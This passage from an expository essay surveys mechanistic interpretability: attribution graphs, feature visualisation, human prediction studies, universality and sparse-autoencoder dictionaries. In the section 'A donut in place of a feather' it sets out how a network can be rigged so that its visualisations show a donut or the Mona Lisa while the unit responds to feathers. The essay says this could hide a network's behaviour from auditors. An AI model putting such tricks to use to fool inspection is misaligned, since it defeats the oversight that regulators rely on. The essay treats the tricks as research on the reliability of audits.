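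*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path from Dallas. A map over the words of the prompt could not have shown the Texas step, because "Texas" isn't one of them. The researchers tested this step in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

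This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but the example was selected from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What the error terms hide

An error term contributes to later features but has no recorded causes, so a trace stops when it reaches one. The losses accumulate with each step. If features and words supply 80 per cent of the input at every step and errors supply the rest, only 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of the influence is still traceable after three steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important features is explained, and the stricter replacement score measures how much influence can be traced back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for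 replacement.

Sometimes a graph contains too many error terms to explain what the model did. In one case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with erratic capital letters and misspellings. Almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the explanation is right, because in the method of Ameisen and colleagues the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses, which guarantees the match. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how much they can absorb. It changed one fact stored in a language model but kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. Someone who looked only at completeness could have missed that the transcoder no longer fitted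 the model.

Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, which neither score measures. Asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because it was attending to the letter B. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention calculation, which is treated as fixed. The team published follow-up work on tracing attention that July on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model may invent an answer because something switched off its "can't answer" features.

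### How faithful the graphs are

Even a transcoder with small errors might reach the same results as the model by a different route. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms return the same list. Cross-layer transcoders may skip intermediate steps, because an early feature can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested them on a small logical network whose true circuit the experimenters knew. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers. A graph with a direct route from Dallas to Austin might therefore show a real shortcut in the model or one that the transcoder introduced.

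Interventions in the original model can expose such differences. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put all the effects in the right order. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the rebuilt model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of causes in a graph are therefore less reliable than single links.

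Some of these checks are also easier to pass than they look. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their interventions hold part of the model fixed, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. They give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

Later work has extended the method with similar results. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe replications on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. *DifFRACT* (2026) built graphs for an image generator and found that they predicted the effects of switching features off about as well as Anthropic's did, although the 86 test cases came from the paper's own case studies. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (2026) trained a classifier that could predict which reasoning steps were wrong from the structure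 of their graphs. The graphs therefore contain information about how a calculation is going, but a graph can be useful for prediction without being a correct account of the calculation.

### Limits of the methods and of interpretation

Most of these limits belong to particular methods. Nothing about neural networks requires a map that doesn't depend on the weights, a graph that treats attention as fixed, or a transcoder with large errors. In one comparison, replacing a separate transcoder for each layer with a cross-layer one raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, but it also introduced the false shortcuts. The impossibility theorem restricts only people who have nothing but the scores, since anyone who can run networks A and B at 1.5 and 2.5 will see which one's output rises.

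Sundararajan and colleagues observe that people also assign blame by comparison, imagining what would have happened without the cause, and they have to decide what "without" means. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, no further research could settle whether x₁ should get all the credit or half of it. But a small increase in x₁ raises the output, a small increase in x₂ does not, and setting either to 0 brings the output to 0. Someone who knows this understands the function completely. The division of credit is a convention for summarising the function, so we can interpret it even though the division is arbitrary.

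Researchers cannot test every combination of changes in a large network, so interventions usually support an explanation without proving it. Biology has the same limit. Attribution also needs a list of parts to divide the credit among. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, but inside a network they are the features a transcoder learns, and no attribution score can establish that those features are the right units.

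## What feature visualisations can and cannot show

People can read an attribution graph only if they know what its features represent. For image networks, the best-known way to find out is feature visualisation, which searches for an input that activates a neuron or feature as strongly as possible. Many ideas about what image networks learn come from the resulting pictures, so it matters how far people can trust them.

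### Searching for the strongest image

Let a(x) be the activation that an image x produces. The search, called activation maximisation, starts from random noise. At each step the program calculates the gradient of the activation and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η sets the step size. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the program finds a local maximum, because it only moves towards higher activation. A very different image might activate the neuron more.

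The two-pixel edge detector from earlier computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of the left and right pixels, each between 0 and 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.4), the search brightens the left pixel and darkens the right until it reaches (1, 0), the sharpest possible edge.

In a real network the same procedure mostly produces noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns, which they think are closely related to adversarial examples. Programs therefore maximise

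a(x) − λR(x),

where R, the regulariser, is a penalty on images that look unnatural and λ sets its weight.

For the edge detector, let R be (x₁ − x₂)², which penalises contrast, and write d for x₁ − x₂. The program now maximises d − λd², which peaks at d = 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 the best difference is 0.5, and with λ = 2 it is 0.25. The neuron still responds most to a sharp edge, but the picture shows a soft one only because of R. Neither the neuron nor R determines the overall brightness, since (0.75, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.4) score the same, so it depends on where the search began. Not everything in such a picture, then, is there because it raised the activation.

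Some regularisers penalise or blur fine detail, which also suppresses genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest use a learned model of what photographs look like. These produce the most realistic images, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the model of photographs.

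Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this mixture explicit. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor is an assumption about which images are likely, regardless of what the neuron responds to. The most probable image can also be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about forty tails.

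### Interpreted before anyone looks

Fabian Offert had made a more general version of this objection years earlier. *"I know it when I see it"* (Offert, 2017) argues that people have to see a network to understand it intuitively, and that the two technical steps needed to make it visible already interpret the feature. The first step reduces the network's states, which are points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, to three dimensions or fewer. The second adds a regulariser that pulls the result of activation maximisation towards natural images, because plain activation maximisation gives noise.

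Offert calls the network's internal states non-concepts, meaning they have no intuitive equivalent in the world and can only be described by what they are not. His example is the word analogy that leads from "king" to "queen". The computed vector usually lands between words, and the software returns a ranked list of its neighbours. He recommends showing many images of an internal state instead of a single one.

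He is right about regularisation. The point about dimensions applies better to scatter plots of activation vectors than to activation maximisation, which produces an image as large as the network's ordinary inputs. Processing a picture before anyone sees it need not make it misleading either, because a researcher can vary the regulariser and see what stays the same. In the edge example, the contrast changes with λ but the bright side is always on the left, so the orientation is better evidence about the neuron than the softness is. A point between two words is not necessarily a non-concept, because a phrase may still describe it. Offert (2018), in *Images of Image Machines*, later argued that art historians can use these pictures if they accept the pictures' "peculiar representational status".

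Zhou and colleagues try to improve the assumption about natural images. They use a diffusion model to draw several images from the distribution p(x) exp(βa(x)), rather than searching for one maximum. Here p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, a(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the activation affects the draw. With β = 1, an image is about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an equally common image whose activation is 2 lower. For 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. They didn't know which method had made each set. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for a recent version of activation maximisation.

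Clear pictures are easier to name, but the raters didn't have to predict anything about the feature, so the study doesn't show that the names were right. The diffusion model also has its own biases, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns the network relies on. They have replaced a crude assumption with a much better one, but Offert's objection still applies.

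Feature visualisation can sometimes be checked against a known answer. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied it to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain area known to respond to faces, repeated searches produced face-like images, which is encouraging. However, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye from several runs, which is sensible when people already know to expect a face. For an unknown feature, choosing by eye would favour whatever people find easiest to recognise.

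### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimised images to photographs because optimisation should isolate what causes a neuron to activate. The researchers who studied curve detectors had the same reason. If it does, people who have seen the optimised images should be good at predicting the neuron's behaviour.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well feature visualisations help people predict what activates channels of InceptionV1. Ten people saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With synthetic reference images, they were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs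 as references, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time and gave their correct answers nearly four seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with scores of 72 per cent for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels chosen for their readable visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to about 65 and 73 per cent. This fits Offert's advice to show many images, although extra photographs helped more than extra synthetic images.

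One could object that photographs are bound to help participants more than feature visualisations when the test itself uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people want explanations of how networks process natural images. But participants can do well on such a test without distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what usually appears with it. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who believes that it responds to whole dogs will usually choose the right photograph.

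In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square patch, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more.

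| Reference images | Picking the strongly activating photograph | Picking the less affected copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

On average, the synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. A strategy of always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible scored 63 per cent without any reference images. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the other participants. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so a more precise intervention might reveal an advantage that this test missed, but this is still the most direct test of the claim that optimised images isolate causes.

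### Larger and newer networks

Better networks than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might be easier to interpret, because larger networks have more neurons to devote to separate features and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by using the photograph-picking task on 767 units from nine models, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

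People scored around 80 per cent on every model when they had photographs as references. They did slightly worse on the newer designs than on InceptionV1, though most differences between models were too small to be significant. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every model where the researchers tested both. They also helped less on more accurate models, but part of that decline may come from the method of generating the images, because engineers had tuned most of its settings on InceptionV1.

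For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with those at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply when people had photographs as references, and fell almost to chance when they had synthetic images. People could therefore predict very little about a unit's behaviour just below its maximum from a picture of what activates it most.

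Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since found that the task overstates how interpretable the networks are. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. People should then have scored 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 on a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the wrong photograph by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. Relative to these baselines, the transformer is easier to interpret than ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower (80 per cent against 83).

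Colin and colleagues therefore used different tasks, and tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the score was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of about the same size that were trained for general use. People found features easiest to locate when they were active in small, confined regions.

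Accuracy on standard benchmarks didn't predict these scores, but with only six models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. More worryingly, people described DINOv2's features with more confidence than any other model's, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for locating features and the lowest agreement between people's descriptions. Since every participant saw synthetic images and photographs together, the study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed.

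### A donut in place of a feather

People may do badly with visualisations because the pictures are hard to read, but a clear picture can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut.

The trick takes six units. F responds to feathers and D to donuts. E is a small classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With k a large constant, the other three work essentially as follows:

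- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

For a photograph of a feather, E is 1, F is perhaps 8 and D is 0. With k set to 100, B is then 0 and C is 8, so A is 8. During activation maximisation E is 0, so C stays at 0 and A equals D. The program therefore raises A by making the image more like a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

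A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that respond only at the levels synthetic images reach. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody expects training to build such circuits by accident. The tricks matter mainly for audits, since a company could use them to hide what its network does from a regulator who relied on visualisations. But they depend on synthetic images taking a different path through the network from photographs, and that can happen without deception. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing activations in an unaltered InceptionV1, layer by layer. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.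 A class's visualisation scored close to 0 against photographs of that class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. That seems right for the path an image takes through the network, but a visualisation can still identify what a unit responds to. For example, the unaltered unit for feathers responds to feathers, and its visualisation shows them. The test also covered only units in the last layer, so it doesn't show how well visualisations work for simpler features such as curves.

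They also proved a limit on how well the strongest and weakest images can predict the activation for another image. Suppose a user knows both images and their activations. Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no rule based only on this information can guarantee a smaller maximum error, or even guarantee to identify which extreme a new activation is closer to.

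Two very simple units show why:

| Image (two pixels) | Unit 1: 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | Unit 2: 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), both white | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), both black | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), left white | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units have the same strongest and weakest images, but they respond in opposite ways to the third. Even a user who knows that both are weighted sums may be unable to tell them apart. Like the impossibility theorem for attribution, this limit applies only to a user who can't run the units on other inputs.

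### Songs, dates and briefcases

With text, researchers more often collect real sentences that strongly activate a neuron than generate artificial ones. This avoids the regulariser, but the neuron can seem to represent different things depending on which dataset the sentences come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions on the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

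To see how common this was, the researchers collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of various neurons, using one of four datasets at a time. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences came from a neuron, a random direction in activation space or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random draws. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

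Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the model's activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common. In the same way, the northernmost towns in Norway have fishing harbours and those in Chile lie in a desert, but "north" means neither fishing nor desert.

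The neuron might be polysemantic and respond to all three kinds of sentence. Each pattern would then be accurate but incomplete, and a researcher with one dataset would still mistake it for a full description. The researchers also found evidence of directions that keep their meaning across datasets, so strong examples are not always misleading. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a direction is a feature.

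*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early features in vision transformers are often active in only a few patches of a photograph, sometimes just one, so viewers learn little from the whole photograph even when it strongly activates the feature. The paper shows the patches with the strongest activation instead.

### Pictures as hypotheses

The best defence of feature visualisation is that its pictures are hypotheses, which researchers then have to check by other means. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that on its own the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". In one of their examples, the first picture for a neuron in InceptionV1 suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several different pictures, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better description. They then checked photographs that activated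 the neuron, which mostly showed fur but included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Researchers studying curve detectors went much further in their checks, even rebuilding the circuit by hand.

This defence deals well with the theorem and the deceptive networks. Someone who shows unit A photographs of feathers and donuts will soon discover the trick. Geirhos and colleagues accept this use of the method, recommending it for exploration but not confirmation. However, they warn auditors that people can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most strongly.

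The defence works against the illusion in BERT only if the check uses data from a different source. A researcher who tested the song hypothesis on more questions from Quora would confirm it.

Treating visualisations as a source of hypotheses is a less successful defence against the experiments with people, because photographs are easier to collect and suggested hypotheses that were at least as good. Synthetic images can still help in particular cases. For example, the photographs that most strongly activated one curve detector were full of clocks, while its visualisations were not. But researchers chose that neuron for close study, whereas the experiments sampled units across the network, so the experiments are a better guide to how useful a visualisation of an unfamiliar unit is.

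Offert's objection is the hardest to answer in this way, because a check can reject a wrong hypothesis but can't supply one that the regulariser removed. Suppose a neuron responds both to fur and to a fine pattern that looks like noise. A program that blurs fine detail will show only fur, and photographs of fur will activate the neuron, so the check will succeed even though the fine pattern has been missed. To find that pattern, a researcher would also have to look at the unregularised pictures and test whether adding their noise to an ordinary photograph affects the neuron.

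## Whether there is one set of features to be found

Researchers who test what a neuron, direction or dictionary entry responds to assume that it is a sensible unit to test. If networks have definite units, as Olah and colleagues claimed, networks that learn from similar data should develop similar features, a claim known as universality. Separate attempts to list the features of one network should also produce similar lists.

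### How to compare two networks

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron is difficult because they may differ in size, and even networks with the same design may store the same feature in different places. Researchers therefore often run both networks on the same inputs and compare which inputs each one represents as similar.

A common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. Write one network's activation vectors as the rows of a table X, with one row for each input, and the other's as the rows of Y. Subtract its average from each column. Then

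CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Another measure considers only near neighbours. It lists the k inputs closest to each input in both networks, and takes the average share of entries that the two lists have in common.

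Suppose each of two very simple networks places six things on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

All six have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is a perfect 1. But network A places the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while network B places the fruit in the middle, and CKA is only 0.25.

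A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, two unrelated networks share about 1 per cent of their nearest neighbours. For CKA, the chance score depends on the number of entries in each vector. If every activation is an independent random number, CKA on 1,000 inputs is about 0.09 for vectors with 100 entries, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000. Random vectors with many entries all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so any two sets of them have similar arrangements. Two wide networks can therefore get a high CKA score even if they have nothing in common.

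### From global to local agreement

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what people see are shadows of a more fundamental world. A photograph of a beach and a sentence describing that beach would both be shadows of the same scene.

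Huh and colleagues compared which images each of 78 vision models represented as similar, and found that models that did well on many tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. They also gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

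More capable models tend to be larger, so any effect of size on the score could be mistaken for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this. It shuffled one network's inputs, so that its vector for a beach might be paired with the other network's vector for a bus, and measured how much agreement remained by chance. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the correction left much weaker evidence for global convergence, but networks still agreed on which inputs are near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. In the example above, good networks would tend to put the cat next to the dog but may differ on whether animals are closer to vehicles or to fruit.

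Even perfect agreement on these measures wouldn't show that networks share features. Rotating all of a network's activation vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the rotated copy scores 1 against the original. But each neuron in the copy responds to a mixture of what several neurons in the original respond to. To test universality in the original sense, researchers have to match individual units across networks.

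*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons that activate on the same pieces of text in all of them. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had such counterparts, and those usually had a clear interpretation. This is evidence against the idea that neurons are universal, but weaker evidence against the idea that features are, because two models could share a feature that one stores in a single neuron and the other spreads over twenty.

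### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that produce identical outputs in different ways. Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so running it at every position produces the whole image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations on them. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks to draw the same pictures in the ordinary way, by gradually reducing their errors.

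The two skulls look almost identical. Because the inputs are positions, each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which shows one step of the drawing. In the bred network these internal pictures were orderly, and changing one weight could open or close the skull's mouth. In the trained network they were a patchwork, and changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's version a fractured, entangled representation.

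A separate control for the mouth does not help a network that draws a single skull, but orderly parts may help a good deal in a network that has to classify a million photographs. Kumar and colleagues therefore offer the extension to large networks as a hypothesis. But the experiment refutes one argument for universality, that the task alone determines the features, because the features depended on how the search for a solution proceeded even though the task was the same.

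Even when networks learn the same feature, people might not be able to understand it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between the form of a representation, how widely networks share it, and whether people can understand it. They also mention a hypothesis that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match responses in human brains. If this is right, a feature's being shared would still be only weak evidence that people can understand it, since people can't describe most of what their own visual system does.

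### Different dictionaries for one network

Even when the network stays the same, two attempts to list its features can give largely different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same language model, text and settings each time, and changed only the random numbers from which the autoencoder's training started. They paired the entries of the resulting dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its two directions were similar enough. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the entries were shared.

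They conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way of breaking up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. That seems right about any single dictionary, but low overlap doesn't rule out a definite list, because each dictionary might contain a different sample from the same longer list. If the model had F features and each training run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would share a fraction 131,000/F of their entries. An overlap of 30 per cent would mean that F is about 437,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, from how many fish in the first catch are caught again in the second.

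The estimate is only an illustration, and it is probably too low even if a definite list exists, because some features will be easier to find than others and will turn up in both runs. A researcher could test the idea behind it by pooling the dictionaries from more and more seeds and counting the new entries each time. If the model has a definite list, new entries should become rare. If they keep appearing at the same rate, the dictionaries are more likely to be arbitrary ways of dividing up the space.

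Some of the disagreement also comes from the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the usual penalty on the sum of the numbers in the code learned more of the same features across seeds than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, even at the same level of sparsity.

### Whether dictionary entries are basic units

Researchers also have to choose how large a dictionary to train. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives the basic units. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some could replace similar entries in the smaller dictionary, while others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had missed something.

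The entries in a larger dictionary can be divided into parts, so a larger dictionary may not be closer to complete. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary instead of on activation vectors. For example, it broke down an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 entries, the second autoencoder used only 2,304 parts, describing each entry with about four of them, and accounted for roughly 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. Many of the parts resembled entries in smaller dictionaries.

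If Einstein's direction were exactly "scientist" plus "Germany" plus "famous person", the model would have no separate feature for him, and the entry would be just a combination, like "red square" in the earlier example. Since 45 per cent of the direction is left over, the model may well also represent something specific to Einstein. But "Einstein" and "scientist" can't both be basic units if one partly consists of the other. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of different sizes and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible, although it means giving up on finding a single list with this tool.

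In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To measure how interpretable the entries were, they had a language model describe each entry from examples, then checked how well the description predicted where the entry was active. Entries from the trained and random models got similar scores.

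A random network has learned nothing, so the structure must come from elsewhere. Text is sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a network with random weights still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. An autoencoder can recover an entry for "Tuesday" from those vectors. This result doesn't show that the features of trained models are illusory, because the scores don't distinguish an entry for one word from an entry for a subtle idea. But a dictionary of well-labeled entries is not, on its own, evidence that a network learned those features. Attribution maps had the same weakness, since they outlined the bird even after researchers had scrambled the network's weights.

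### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata, who studied the curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes interpreting a network without using a second one. In his October 2026 essay, he argues that a network's own neurons are its legible parts. If he is right, the problem with seeds largely disappears for a given network, because every researcher would be studying the same neurons, which are fixed by its weights.

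Researchers had turned away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. The standard example was 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Cammarata helped to make that example famous, but he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology news report, explains how his team reached this reading. When they searched for the image that activates the neuron most strongly, they adjusted the regulariser to keep the search close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also found that round faces, balls and wheels suppress the neuron, while pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activate it. On this account, the old visualisations showed whiskers and fur because the training photographs contain so many cats and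 dogs that the search drifted towards them.

This is a plausible correction. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that synthetic images and photographs take different paths through most of InceptionV1. The suppressing images are especially useful evidence, because there would be no reason for round shapes to suppress a neuron that detects two unrelated things. But the new pictures depend on a regulariser, as the old ones did, and "V shape" is such a loose description that many photographs contain one. The tests that worked for curve detectors could also test this claim. A V-shape detector should respond to plain drawn Vs without an animal or car, respond less as the point of the V becomes rounder, and receive its input through weights that combine two slanting lines. The V-shape interpretation should also explain the response to cat legs.

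Cammarata has also withdrawn a second example. In *Zoom In*, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread into neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. The paper explained this as superposition, with the network storing the car among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only circuit of this kind he ever saw, and as far as he knows nobody has published another. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as a car does from the front. They then feed both the car circuits and the dog circuits.

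### What clean neurons would and wouldn't rule out

The withdrawn circuit was the main example of superposition in a real image network, so losing it weakens the evidence that superposition happens in such networks. Superposition did still happen in the very small networks that arranged five features in a pentagon.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different, though people often conflate them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the features are at right angles and both fit in the layer's two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and reinterpreting one neuron is weak evidence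 against superposition elsewhere in the network.

A comment under that post describes a neuron that activates more strongly when a system gets warmer, but sometimes also when two separate gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic. Similarly, the neuron in the V-shape reading looked like a mixture until somebody found the right concept. These examples both support and weaken Cammarata's argument. Some apparent mixtures will turn out to be single features, but a determined interpreter can also invent a concept to cover almost any mixture, and only further predictions can distinguish the two.

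### Recursive generalization

Some odd neurons have no single concept behind them. For most of these, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates this for pictures with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

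Almost any two things can be linked by a chain of small steps, so a chain that someone thinks of afterwards proves little. Researchers can test the hypothesis by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether each of a neuron's responses appears only after the one it supposedly grew from. Cammarata has now watched neurons grow and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. A useful control would be to mix responses from different neurons and see how often people find an equally convincing history for the made-up combination.

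Even a true history may be awkward to use. Knowing that a neuron began with "iy" explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but wouldn't have let anyone predict that response. An analyst who wants to know everything that activates the neuron has to find all the branches.

### InceptionV1 with better and smaller layers

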